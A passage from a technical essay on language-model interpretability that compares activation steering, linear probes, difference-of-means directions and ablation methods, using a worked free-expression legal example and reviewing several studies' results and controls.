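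$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

Suppose the model is writing about the garden fence, and the next word must be "fence", "rights" or "speech". With invented values of 0, 2 and 3 for $M$, steering towards free expression has this effect:

| Strength | "fence" | "rights" | "speech" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 31.2% | 21.2% |
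| 2 | 6.7% | 32.8% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.1% |

At strength 1 the probabilities have changed a lot, but a model that always picks the most likely word still writes "fence", so the experimenter sees no effect in the text. At 2 the content changes, and by 4 the model writes "speech" almost regardless of whether it fits the sentence. The probability of "rights" rises and then falls, because a word becomes more likely only while its $M$ is above the average for the words the model currently predicts, and that average increases with strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and only those with the highest $M$ keep rising in probability.

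They found similar patterns in eleven real language models. The share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for a medical direction included "cardiovascular" and "patients". They also prove that, if the direction is added at every token, a transformer's output in the limit of increasing strength depends only on the direction, not on the prompt. The clerk's case and the fence dispute would then get the same continuation. In practice, the text often breaks down well before that point. When asked how a car engine works, one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steered models kept repeating "high-pressure, and high-pressure".

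Even weak steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At strengths near zero, this damage grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing a strength below that limit that brings out the concept most without exceeding a set loss in quality.

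Their theory treats each concept as a set of words and assumes that a text contains words from only one concept, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. This assumption fits free expression badly, as the example of the bus driver who turned her back on the mayor shows. For a direction that encodes only vocabulary, the theory predicts a smooth rise in speech words under steering.

The best strength also depends on the prompt, so *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) chooses it separately for each input, to place the edited activation in a region where the model's behaviour is stable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) predicts from the first few generated tokens whether steering will succeed, with a score of around 0.7 out of 1 on concepts not used to train the predictor. An average over many cases can therefore hide the fact that a method works very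 well on some and fails on the rest.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

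| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every steering method, and its lead was much larger in the bigger model. Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

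Later work has had better results with SAEs. Wu and colleagues had taken their concepts from automatic feature labels, and they attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to the quality of those labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) relabelled features using labelled datasets and found that they steer far better than the benchmark had suggested, though still not quite as well as prompting. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps only the features that raise the probability of keywords typical of a reasoning strategy, less than 1% of the total, and ranks them by how well they control the model. This method beat existing ones by more than 15% in control effectiveness. For free expression, though, a keyword filter would favour features that produce words about speech.

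Steering's loss to prompting matters less for causal questions than for practical ones. An instruction to decide the fence dispute on free-expression grounds will change the opinion, but it also changes activations throughout the model, so the result doesn't show which representation caused the change. The benchmark is still a reason for caution about negative results, because if probe directions and SAE features generally steer this poorly, a failure to steer with one of them is weak evidence about the legal concept.

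### What a feature's label describes

Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. Steering with a feature may not have the effect its label suggests. For example, a feature in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) was active on names of months, but steering with it made the model output the digits of years.

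Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of steering can also change with its strength. They labelled one feature in Qwen3 1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have made them more frequent. The unsteered model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?", but this fell to 34.4% at a steering strength of +500 and to zero at +1,000. At +500, the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought. Much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary.

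They found a cleaner example in Gemma 2 2B, using a feature with a similar label. A push of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as before. The label described the texts on which the feature was active, but steering also produced a style that nobody could have predicted from the label.

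Researchers don't know how common this is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent case, but at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was also degenerating. Their labels also came from a limited pool of texts. Still, a researcher can't infer from a label such as "First Amendment" that steering with the feature will produce First Amendment analysis, because it might only make the tone more formal.

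### Controls for a steering experiment

Suppose steering along a free-expression direction raises the share of fence-dispute opinions that discuss free expression from 2% to 40%. Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so the experimenter should repeat the run with many random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. If the free-expression direction were no different from a random one, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all of 50 random directions would be 1 in 51.

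Random directions also affect the model's output. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared 50 of them with a push away from three related features at once, matched so that the activations moved about equally far. The random pushes reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third but mostly left it on task. The three-feature push sometimes produced recipes that kept their structure but had meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions.

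Outperforming random directions is easy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. A harder comparison uses directions for other legal principles, such as due process and equal protection, built from similar cases in the same way. The experimenter steers with each direction and scores each opinion for every principle. If the due-process direction also makes 35% of the fence opinions discuss free expression, the original effect came mostly from steering toward constitutional language in general.

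Pushing in the opposite direction should make free expression less prominent. Fence disputes can't show this because the share starts at 2%, so the experimenter needs cases like the clerk's, where the unsteered model discusses the principle. She also has to determine the sign in advance, using other cases, because measures of association often don't reveal it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a program that assumed the wrong sign recorded zero effect for a feature that did have an effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a feature's coefficient and its measured steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the group.

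The result at a single strength can mislead, so the experimenter should report the dose-response curve, meaning the effect at every strength tried. For one feature in Qwen, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a strength of −1,000 to 50% with no steering and 98.6% at +500. For another, the share rose and then fell to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or gibberish, so the fall isn't evidence of a change of style.

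This makes a fluency check essential, but the usual ones are too lenient. Programs that look for loops and very short answers flagged none of the text in some runs, even though its vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Checking how predictable the text is to the unsteered model doesn't help much either, because repeated phrases are highly predictable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend also comparing the variety of vocabulary with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. Judicial prose is repetitive even without steering, so a lawyer should also read a sample of the opinions.

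The scoring should include cases that free expression governs and cases that it doesn't. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates a model's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from its general readiness to say yes. The standard measures are

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the rate of correct yeses, $F$ the rate of false ones, and $z$ converts a rate to standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an unsteered model invokes free expression in 84% of the cases that the principle governs and 16% of the others, and steering raises these figures to 98% and 50%. The ability to discriminate, $d'$, is about 2 both times, while $c$ falls from 0 to about −1. Steering has made the model readier to invoke free expression everywhere, including in the printer's case about late delivery, and no better at recognising where it applies.

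### A pilot on normative judgements

Few researchers have steered models on legal material. One study steers open models towards free expression in Supreme Court cases. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) is related, but it suppresses individual neurons instead of adding a direction. A third study, by two researchers in AI and law, steers judgements of right and wrong.

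Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, worked with pairs of unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …". They ran both sentences through Llama 3 8B Instruct and subtracted one set of feed-forward outputs at the last token from the other. They then added the difference, scaled to length 1, at the last token of the original sentence, in ten layers:

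$$\tilde h = h+\frac{\alpha\, s\,\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}\,v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $h$, and $s$ is +1 or −1. A trial push on the same pair determined $s$, so that positive $\alpha$ favours a permissive judgement. The outcome was the change in the model's preference for next words like "acceptable" over ones like "wrong".

Activations in this model have 4,096 entries, so $h$ is at least 64 times as long as $\sigma$. Even at the highest strength, 1.2, the push at each layer was at most 0.6% as long as that layer's feed-forward output.

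Liga and Yu ran the same kind of edit on neutral prompts, such as "The weather today is …", to decide how large a shift counted as an effect. They set the threshold at 0.078, which only 5% of the neutral trials exceeded. A shift of that size changes the odds between the two groups of words by about 8%. Of 284 moral pairs, 20.1% passed the threshold in the expected direction at strength 1.2, but the threshold came from neutral trials at strengths up to 1.0, so this result has no neutral comparison at the same strength. At strength 1.0, only 3.5% of the pairs passed, which is no higher than the 5% rate on neutral prompts.

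The results looked much better when Liga and Yu pushed individual neurons in two late layers, choosing those whose values differed most between the two sentences. With five or ten neurons per layer, positive $\alpha$ shifted the judgement and negative $\alpha$ reversed the shift in every pair. With one neuron per layer, the figures were 89.1% for positive $\alpha$ and 88.7% for negative $\alpha$. But the threshold was only half as high, and they had again set the signs by trial. Any neuron with a small, roughly linear influence on the next word would push the output one way with positive $\alpha$ and the other way with negative $\alpha$. Testing whether the selection mattered would require treating randomly chosen neurons the same way. Liga and Yu list random directions among their next steps.

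The 852 neutral outputs that Liga and Yu compared were identical with and without steering. This is weak evidence that the edit was specific, because the program applied it only at the last input position and such small shifts seldom change the most likely word. Many of the 284 pairs also paraphrase the same few contrasts, so they amount to fewer than 284 independent tests. Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the best steering strength using the same pairs on which they report results, tested only one model, and looked only at the next word.

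Each direction comes from the same pair used to test it, which is another problem for legal use. A direction taken from the difference between saving lives and saving face may be of little use for questions about stealing, let alone a dispute about dismissal. Results may not carry over to related models either. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied errors of judgement such as neglecting base rates. A direction that controlled these errors in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length.

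### Why control does not establish use

A model may hardly use a free-expression direction even if the direction passes every control. To pass, the direction must have a stronger effect than random directions and those for other principles. The effect must also reverse when the direction is subtracted and vary smoothly with the amount added, and the text must stay fluent.

Imagine that the model's preference for a free-expression opinion is

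$$F = 5c + 0.05s,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains phrases typical of such cases and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is how far the activation extends along the free-expression direction. In the clerk's case $c=1$ and $s=4$, which makes $F=5.2$. In the fence dispute $c=0$ and $s=0.5$, which makes $F=0.025$. The natural contrast is 5.175, and the direction supplies only 0.175 of it, or about 3%. The phrases supply the rest.

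Now the experimenter steers the fence dispute until $s$ has risen by 100. $F$ rises by 5, almost as much as the natural contrast. Lowering $s$ by 100 in the clerk's case lowers $F$ by 5, and the dose-response curve is a straight line. Random directions that leave $c$ and $s$ unchanged have no effect. The steering effect is real, but the push is about 29 times as large as the difference between the two cases. If values of $s$ between −20 and 20 had no effect on the later layers, the direction would play no part in the model's ordinary opinions, yet a large enough push would still change $F$.

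None of the controls detects this, because they all use the same oversized push. The entity-recognition feature that Che and Li re-examined also had a strong effect when steered but a negligible role at natural values. A better experiment would keep $s$ within its natural range. In the example, moving the fence dispute from 0.5 to 4 would raise $F$ by only 0.175. Even that experiment would show only what happens when the signal is added to a case that lacks it. The experimenter has to remove the signal to find out how much the clerk's opinion depends on it.

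## Why a direction that reveals a concept may not move the output

Steering can also mislead by failing on a concept that the model does use. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, linear probes detected concepts as well as differences of means did, but steered the model less than half as well. Part of the explanation is geometric and can be shown with an activation that has only two entries.

### A two-number example

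Let the two entries be

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

Here $s$ is +1 if free expression governs the dispute and −1 if it doesn't. The variable $n$ represents variation independent of $s$, such as how formally the facts are written up, and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A probe with weights (1, −1) computes $x_1-x_2=s$, so it recovers the concept perfectly. The second entry contains no information about free expression. The probe gives it a weight only because subtracting it cancels the formality in the first entry.

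Now suppose the later layers compute the opinion from $x_1+x_2=s+2n$. The opinion depends on the concept, since changing $s$ from −1 to +1 raises the sum by 2. But steering along (1, −1) raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same amount, so the sum stays the same at any strength. Steering along the difference of means does raise the sum, because activations average (1, 0) in free-expression cases and (−1, 0) in the others, so the difference points along (1, 0).

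A fence dispute with $s=-1$ and $n=0.5$ has activation (−0.5, 0.5), and the later layers read 0. Adding (2, −2) gives (1.5, −1.5), which raises the probe's score from −1 to 3, far beyond the score of any real free-expression case, but the later layers still read 0. Adding (2, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5), the activation of an equally formal free-expression case, and the later layers read 2. An experimenter who checked the edits with the probe would conclude that the first edit had worked better.

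If $n$ follows a normal curve, four directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Detection (AUC) | Change in $x_1+x_2$ from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the probe's weights | 1.000 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0), the difference of means | 0.921 | 1 |
| (1, 1), what the later layers read | 0.760 | 1.41 |

The better a direction detects the concept, the less it steers the output. The strongest steering direction, (1, 1), is also the least relevant to the legal question, because pushing along it produces the same shift as a change in formality. This push moves the output without changing $s$.

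### Classifier weights and signal patterns

The weights (1, −1) describe how to extract the concept from an activation. The direction (1, 0) describes how activations change when the concept changes, which is the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. The distinction comes from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on linear models of brain-imaging data, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applies it to language models. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example,

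$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the difference of means. The two always agree for the Fisher discriminant, a standard classifier that adjusts the difference of means for how much activations vary within each class.

A researcher can compute a pattern for any linear probe by recording the probe's score on each case and calculating that score's covariance with each entry of the activation. But if the probe tracks speech vocabulary instead of the principle, the pattern will too.

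### From the probe to the difference of means

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested directions all the way from one end to the other. It used the family

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the classes and $I$ the identity matrix. In the two-number example this gives $(1+\lambda,\,-1)$. As $\lambda$ grows from near 0, the direction turns from (1, −1) through (2, −1) towards (1, 0).

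The experiment covered three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. For 14 directions in each case, it measured how well the direction detected the concept and how far it moved the model's preference between true and false answers, or between positive and negative words. The comparison used strengths that changed predictions on neutral sentences equally, so a direction could not score higher just by disturbing the model more.

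Detection was best when $\lambda$ was near $\tau$, the average variance within a class per entry of the activation. The AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 there, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times $\tau$, much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. Much of this gap arises because directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so most of each push went in other directions. If only the part of the push along the difference of means is assumed to have an effect, the predicted steering curve correlates with the measured one at 0.91 or higher in every model and for both concepts.

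The size of the gap is less certain, because it changed when the probe and the steering test used the same text. In the first sentiment test, the probe's activations came from up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means in that test, and the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 76% to 100% of the effect of the difference of means. With matched texts, that figure fell to between 22% and 54%. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts raised it from 64% to 130%, mainly because the difference of means became weaker. In all six combinations, the best region for steering was still closer to the difference of means than the best region for detection was. The gap for a legal principle could be large or small, and anyone measuring it should take the probe's activations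 from the same prompts used for steering.

### Which directions the later layers respond to

In the example, the later layers are insensitive to (1, −1). Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this kind of insensitivity in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts. They represent a concept by a set of words and ask how a small push $v$ changes the total probability of those words. To a first approximation, the change is

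$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv).$$

The matrix $J$ gives the effect of small changes in the activation on the model's score for each possible next token, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation are over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities $p$.

The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the push affects the output at all. In the example, (1, −1) has zero capacity. In the real models, the output was sensitive mainly to a median of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions, and these directions varied with the text. Differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions, while linear probes had only 38% more.

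The second factor, responsiveness, is low when the concept's words are very unlikely in the current context. As long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A fence dispute is therefore a poor test of a free-expression direction, because almost nothing in the context supports an opinion about free expression. A close case about a public employee's speech would be a fairer test.

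The third factor, alignment, is whether the effect favours the concept's words over others. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction for the same concept in different texts, and in most of the models these directions had cosine similarities below 0.2. The effect also depends on which token is changed. Using the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", they calculated the effect of pushing a model towards "green" at each token. The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the calculated effect was 3.2 times larger at the word "green", where alignment was much higher.

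When Shafran and Geva steered on ordinary web text, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept.

They then trained probes whose weights had to lie within the 128 directions of highest average capacity. The median steering score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns evidently helps detection but has almost no effect on the output, like the weight on $x_2$.

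This method is good for finding a better steering direction, but it is a weaker guide to legal reasoning. The formula measures a concept by its words, which works poorly for free expression. The method also selects directions because they affect the output. When steering along one of them changes the output, that is partly a result of the selection, and to that extent it isn't evidence that the model uses the direction in its reasoning.

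### When the difference of means also fails

The difference of means looks safe in the example because the later layers simply add two numbers. In real models, later layers are nonlinear, and the two classes can differ in more than the concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000. Yet steering along the difference of means towards "invented" made the model refuse less and fabricate more, the opposite of the intended effect. Galeone and colleagues suggest that the difference mostly captured the structure of the prompts.

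They also built directions from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token that raises the token's score. Their refusal direction was the average vector for openers such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average for openers such as "Yes" and "The". They built a detection direction the same way, contrasting cautious openers with confident ones. Steering with it reduced fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12, which they interpret as a small but real alignment between knowing and refusing. I doubt that interpretation because the word lists overlap. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

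The refusal direction resembles (1, 1) in the example. It moves the output because it is built from the vectors for output words, regardless of what the model represents about Norlandia. Similarly, a direction built from the vectors for "unconstitutional" and "lawful" would change a legal opinion without revealing anything about free expression.

In a second task, Galeone and colleagues found one direction that both detected and controlled the behaviour. When asked for data in a standard format called JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. A direction built from two output tokens predicted the wrapping, and adding that direction removed it every time. But a direction built from activations was nearly perpendicular to this one, as it was for the invented names. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction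 therefore doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding good moves. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe identified whose turn it was with an AUC of 1.000. The model wrote X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, so a successful push along the difference of means from "X to move" to "O to move" should have produced a number from the other range. The push never produced one at any of six layers or at any strength tested, although very large random pushes disrupted the output.

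Nagar and Tan also used activation patching on 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, replacing the activation at the answer position with the one from the paired board made the model play the paired board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. An activation from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. They conclude that the late layers hold the decision and that the middle-layer turn direction does not by itself cause the move.

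The second conclusion shows only that one way of changing one copy of the information about whose turn it is failed. The same player was to move in both boards of every pair, so the patching tested where the board's layout affects the move and did not test the effect of whose turn it was. The prompt also makes clear whose turn it is, so later layers could get this information from other tokens even if the steered activation indicated the wrong player. The model must distinguish the players somehow, or it couldn't choose numbers from the right range.

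*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) compared adding a direction with copying activations in a model of 25.7 million parameters. The model answered synthetic questions about cause and effect. On some of them it followed a misleading correlation, even though a linear probe could recover the true causal structure. Xun replaced the activations at the tokens that gave the misleading evidence with copies from a counterpart run. On average, this reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour caused by zeroing the evidence.

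Adding a direction at the same layers reduced the model's bias but missed the target. Xun measured the bias by fitting a line to the model's answers against the true effects, where an unbiased model has an intercept of 0. The intercept fell from 0.382 without steering to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still above the 0.08 target Xun had set in advance. The slope, ideally 1, also fell from 0.82 to 0.57, so steering made the answers less sensitive to the true effects as well as less biased.

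Xun attributes the shortfall to linear directions in general. That goes too far, because replacing an activation $h$ with $h'$ is the same as adding $h'-h$, so addition can reproduce any replacement at a given layer and token. The steering vector was an average over many tokens, whereas the copied activations were specific to each token, and the averaging may have lost the information. The two tests also used different measures and different problems. Only 48 of 608 problems met the conditions for the copying test, while the steering test used 50 separate problems. Still, the contrast suggests caution in legal cases, where the information that makes free expression relevant may be spread over the employer's motive, the clerk's post and the mayor's office. One vector added everywhere could fail to capture how these facts relate.

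### Mistakes in both directions

None of the five studies supports inferring that a direction controls the output because it detects a concept accurately. They disagree about whether the difference of means is a good substitute for the probe's weights. Steering with the difference of means worked comparatively well in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* and in Shafran and Geva's experiments, but it made fabrication worse in Gemma and had no effect on the tic-tac-toe moves. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a shift in preference can be too small to change the move a model plays. A researcher steering legal opinions should therefore record the model's preference between outcomes as well as the outcome it writes.

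If steering along a free-expression probe's weights doesn't change the output, the model may still use the concept, as in the two-number example. The sensible next steps are to compute the probe's pattern, try the difference of means, and check whether the later layers respond to either. If no direction changes the output, redundancy could be the reason.

A small change to the example produces the opposite mistake. Suppose the later layers read only $x_2$, so that the opinion depends on formality and not on whether free expression governs the dispute. The probe (1, −1) is still perfect, because the activations haven't changed. Steering along its weights now moves the output, because it changes $x_2$, while steering along the difference of means correctly has no effect. A researcher who relied on the probe would have perfect detection and a smooth dose-response curve for a concept the model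 doesn't use.

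## Ablation: removing a representation

Ablation is a more direct test than steering of whether a model uses a representation, because it removes a signal rather than adding one. But the experimenter has to replace the removed part of the activation with some other value, and the result depends on which value she chooses.

### What to put in its place

The simplest target is a single neuron, meaning one entry in the inner layer of a feed-forward network. The network multiplies a fixed vector by the neuron's value and adds the result to the residual stream. Setting the neuron to zero removes this contribution, while setting it to its average over many inputs removes only what is particular to the current input. Resampling gives the neuron its value from another input, often chosen at random. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that nothing in a transformer's architecture favours any of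 these three methods, although the choice matters a great deal.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 when the city dismisses the clerk for his post and 4 when it dismisses him for missing shifts. Zero looks neutral, but it moves the neuron three times as far as the difference between the cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first, a replacement value $u$ has the dose

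$$\lambda(u)=\frac{2(m-u)}{\Delta}.$$

The unedited value has a dose of 1, the value from the matched case −1, and their midpoint 0. If the unedited value is 6 and the matched value is 4, replacing the unedited value with zero gives a dose of $2(5-0)/(4-6)=-5$, far outside the range between the two cases. Replacing it with an average of 5 gives a dose of 0, which removes exactly the difference between them. But for a pair with values of 5.6 and 5.4, the same average gives a dose of −5. An experimenter who always substitutes zero or the average therefore applies a dose that varies from pair to pair.

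A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also remove directions. If $v$ has length 1, the edit is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)v.$$

An activation that extends 4 along the free-expression direction loses $4v$ and keeps everything perpendicular to $v$. The clerk's case and the fence dispute, which scored 4 and 0.5, now both score 0. This is the $q=0$ case of a formula that Che and Li use to set the score to any value $q$. For a unit direction, the formula is $h'=h+(q-h\cdot v)v$. Zero is a reasonable choice here because it is close to the fence dispute's score. If the scores had been 24 and 20.5, projecting to zero would have shifted the clerk's case by 24 to remove a difference of 3.5, and the average score would have been a better choice. Later layers can also write along $v$ again, so one projection doesn't guarantee that the signal stays removed.

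### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction may leave the concept readable from others. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) therefore removed everything a linear probe could find about a property. They trained a probe for the property, projected out the directions of its weights, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the model still did its ordinary task.

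Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, an early Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In the main experiment, BERT could also see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before they removed anything. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
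|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removing a property harmed word prediction. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.871), but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence. A probe identified them far more accurately than chance, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries at an earlier layer. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing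 the boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, so the effect of removal also depends on the task.

The first row shows that repeated probing can remove too much. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. The two-number example from the discussion of steering shows why this happens. In that example, the activation was $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ represents whether free expression governs the dispute and $n$ represents formality, and the later layers used the sum of the entries.

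| Removal | What is left | What the later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(s+n,\ n)$ | $s+2n$ |
| The probe's weights, (1, −1) | $(s/2+n,\ s/2+n)$ | $s+2n$ |
| Repeated probes | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | $(0,\ n)$ | $n$ |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | $2n$ |

Projecting out the first probe's weights does not change anything the later layers use. It also leaves some trace of $s$, so a second probe finds the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out removes formality along with the concept. Projecting out the difference of means removes $s$ in one step but also removes half of the formality signal. LEACE, which also accounts for the covariance of the activations, subtracts exactly the part that varies with $s$.

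*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical role and the two part-of-speech properties. With the original method, removing random directions harmed word prediction more than removing the property did in two of the three cases. For grammatical role, word-prediction accuracy fell to 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. Targeted removal lowered it only to 79.5% with differences of means and 86.8% with LEACE, while the matching random removals left it at about 94%. The model does seem to use grammatical role, but the apparent drop in accuracy from removing it shrank from 85 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

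As with steering, random directions are a lenient control. Most of them carry little of an activation, so projecting out a few barely changes it, while removing a concept direction may change it much more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses a stricter control. Its random edits have the same size and position as the real ablation and differ only in being unrelated to what the removed part computed.

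### Neurons for legal exam questions

Onami, Ma and colleagues applied ablation to legal questions in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They tested seven open models from five developers on multiple-choice questions from three legal benchmarks: LexEval on Chinese law, the American case-law questions in LexGLUE, and LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams. For comparison, they added medical exam questions (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and translation (WMT19).

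To find the neurons that matter for a task, they computed a score for every neuron $i$ on each training question $x$ with correct answer $y$:

$$A_i=h_i\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

$h_i$ is the neuron's value, and the derivative is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer rises with it. If $h_i$ is 2 and the rate is 0.03, the score is 0.06, which estimates how much probability the answer would lose if the neuron were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the neuron's value falls to zero. The researchers averaged the scores over the training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and ran the model on separate test questions. They zeroed between 1,305 and 9,338 neurons, depending on the model, some of them in attention. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

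In the legal results below, each cell gives the model's accuracy in per cent before editing, after zeroing the top neurons, and after zeroing random neurons.

| Model | LexEval | LexGLUE | LEXam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.5 / 0.0 / 59.9 | 67.8 / 0.2 / 65.0 | 14.2 / 1.4 / 43.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.4 / 0.1 / 66.5 | 70.8 / 0.2 / 71.0 | 24.0 / 4.6 / 31.6 |
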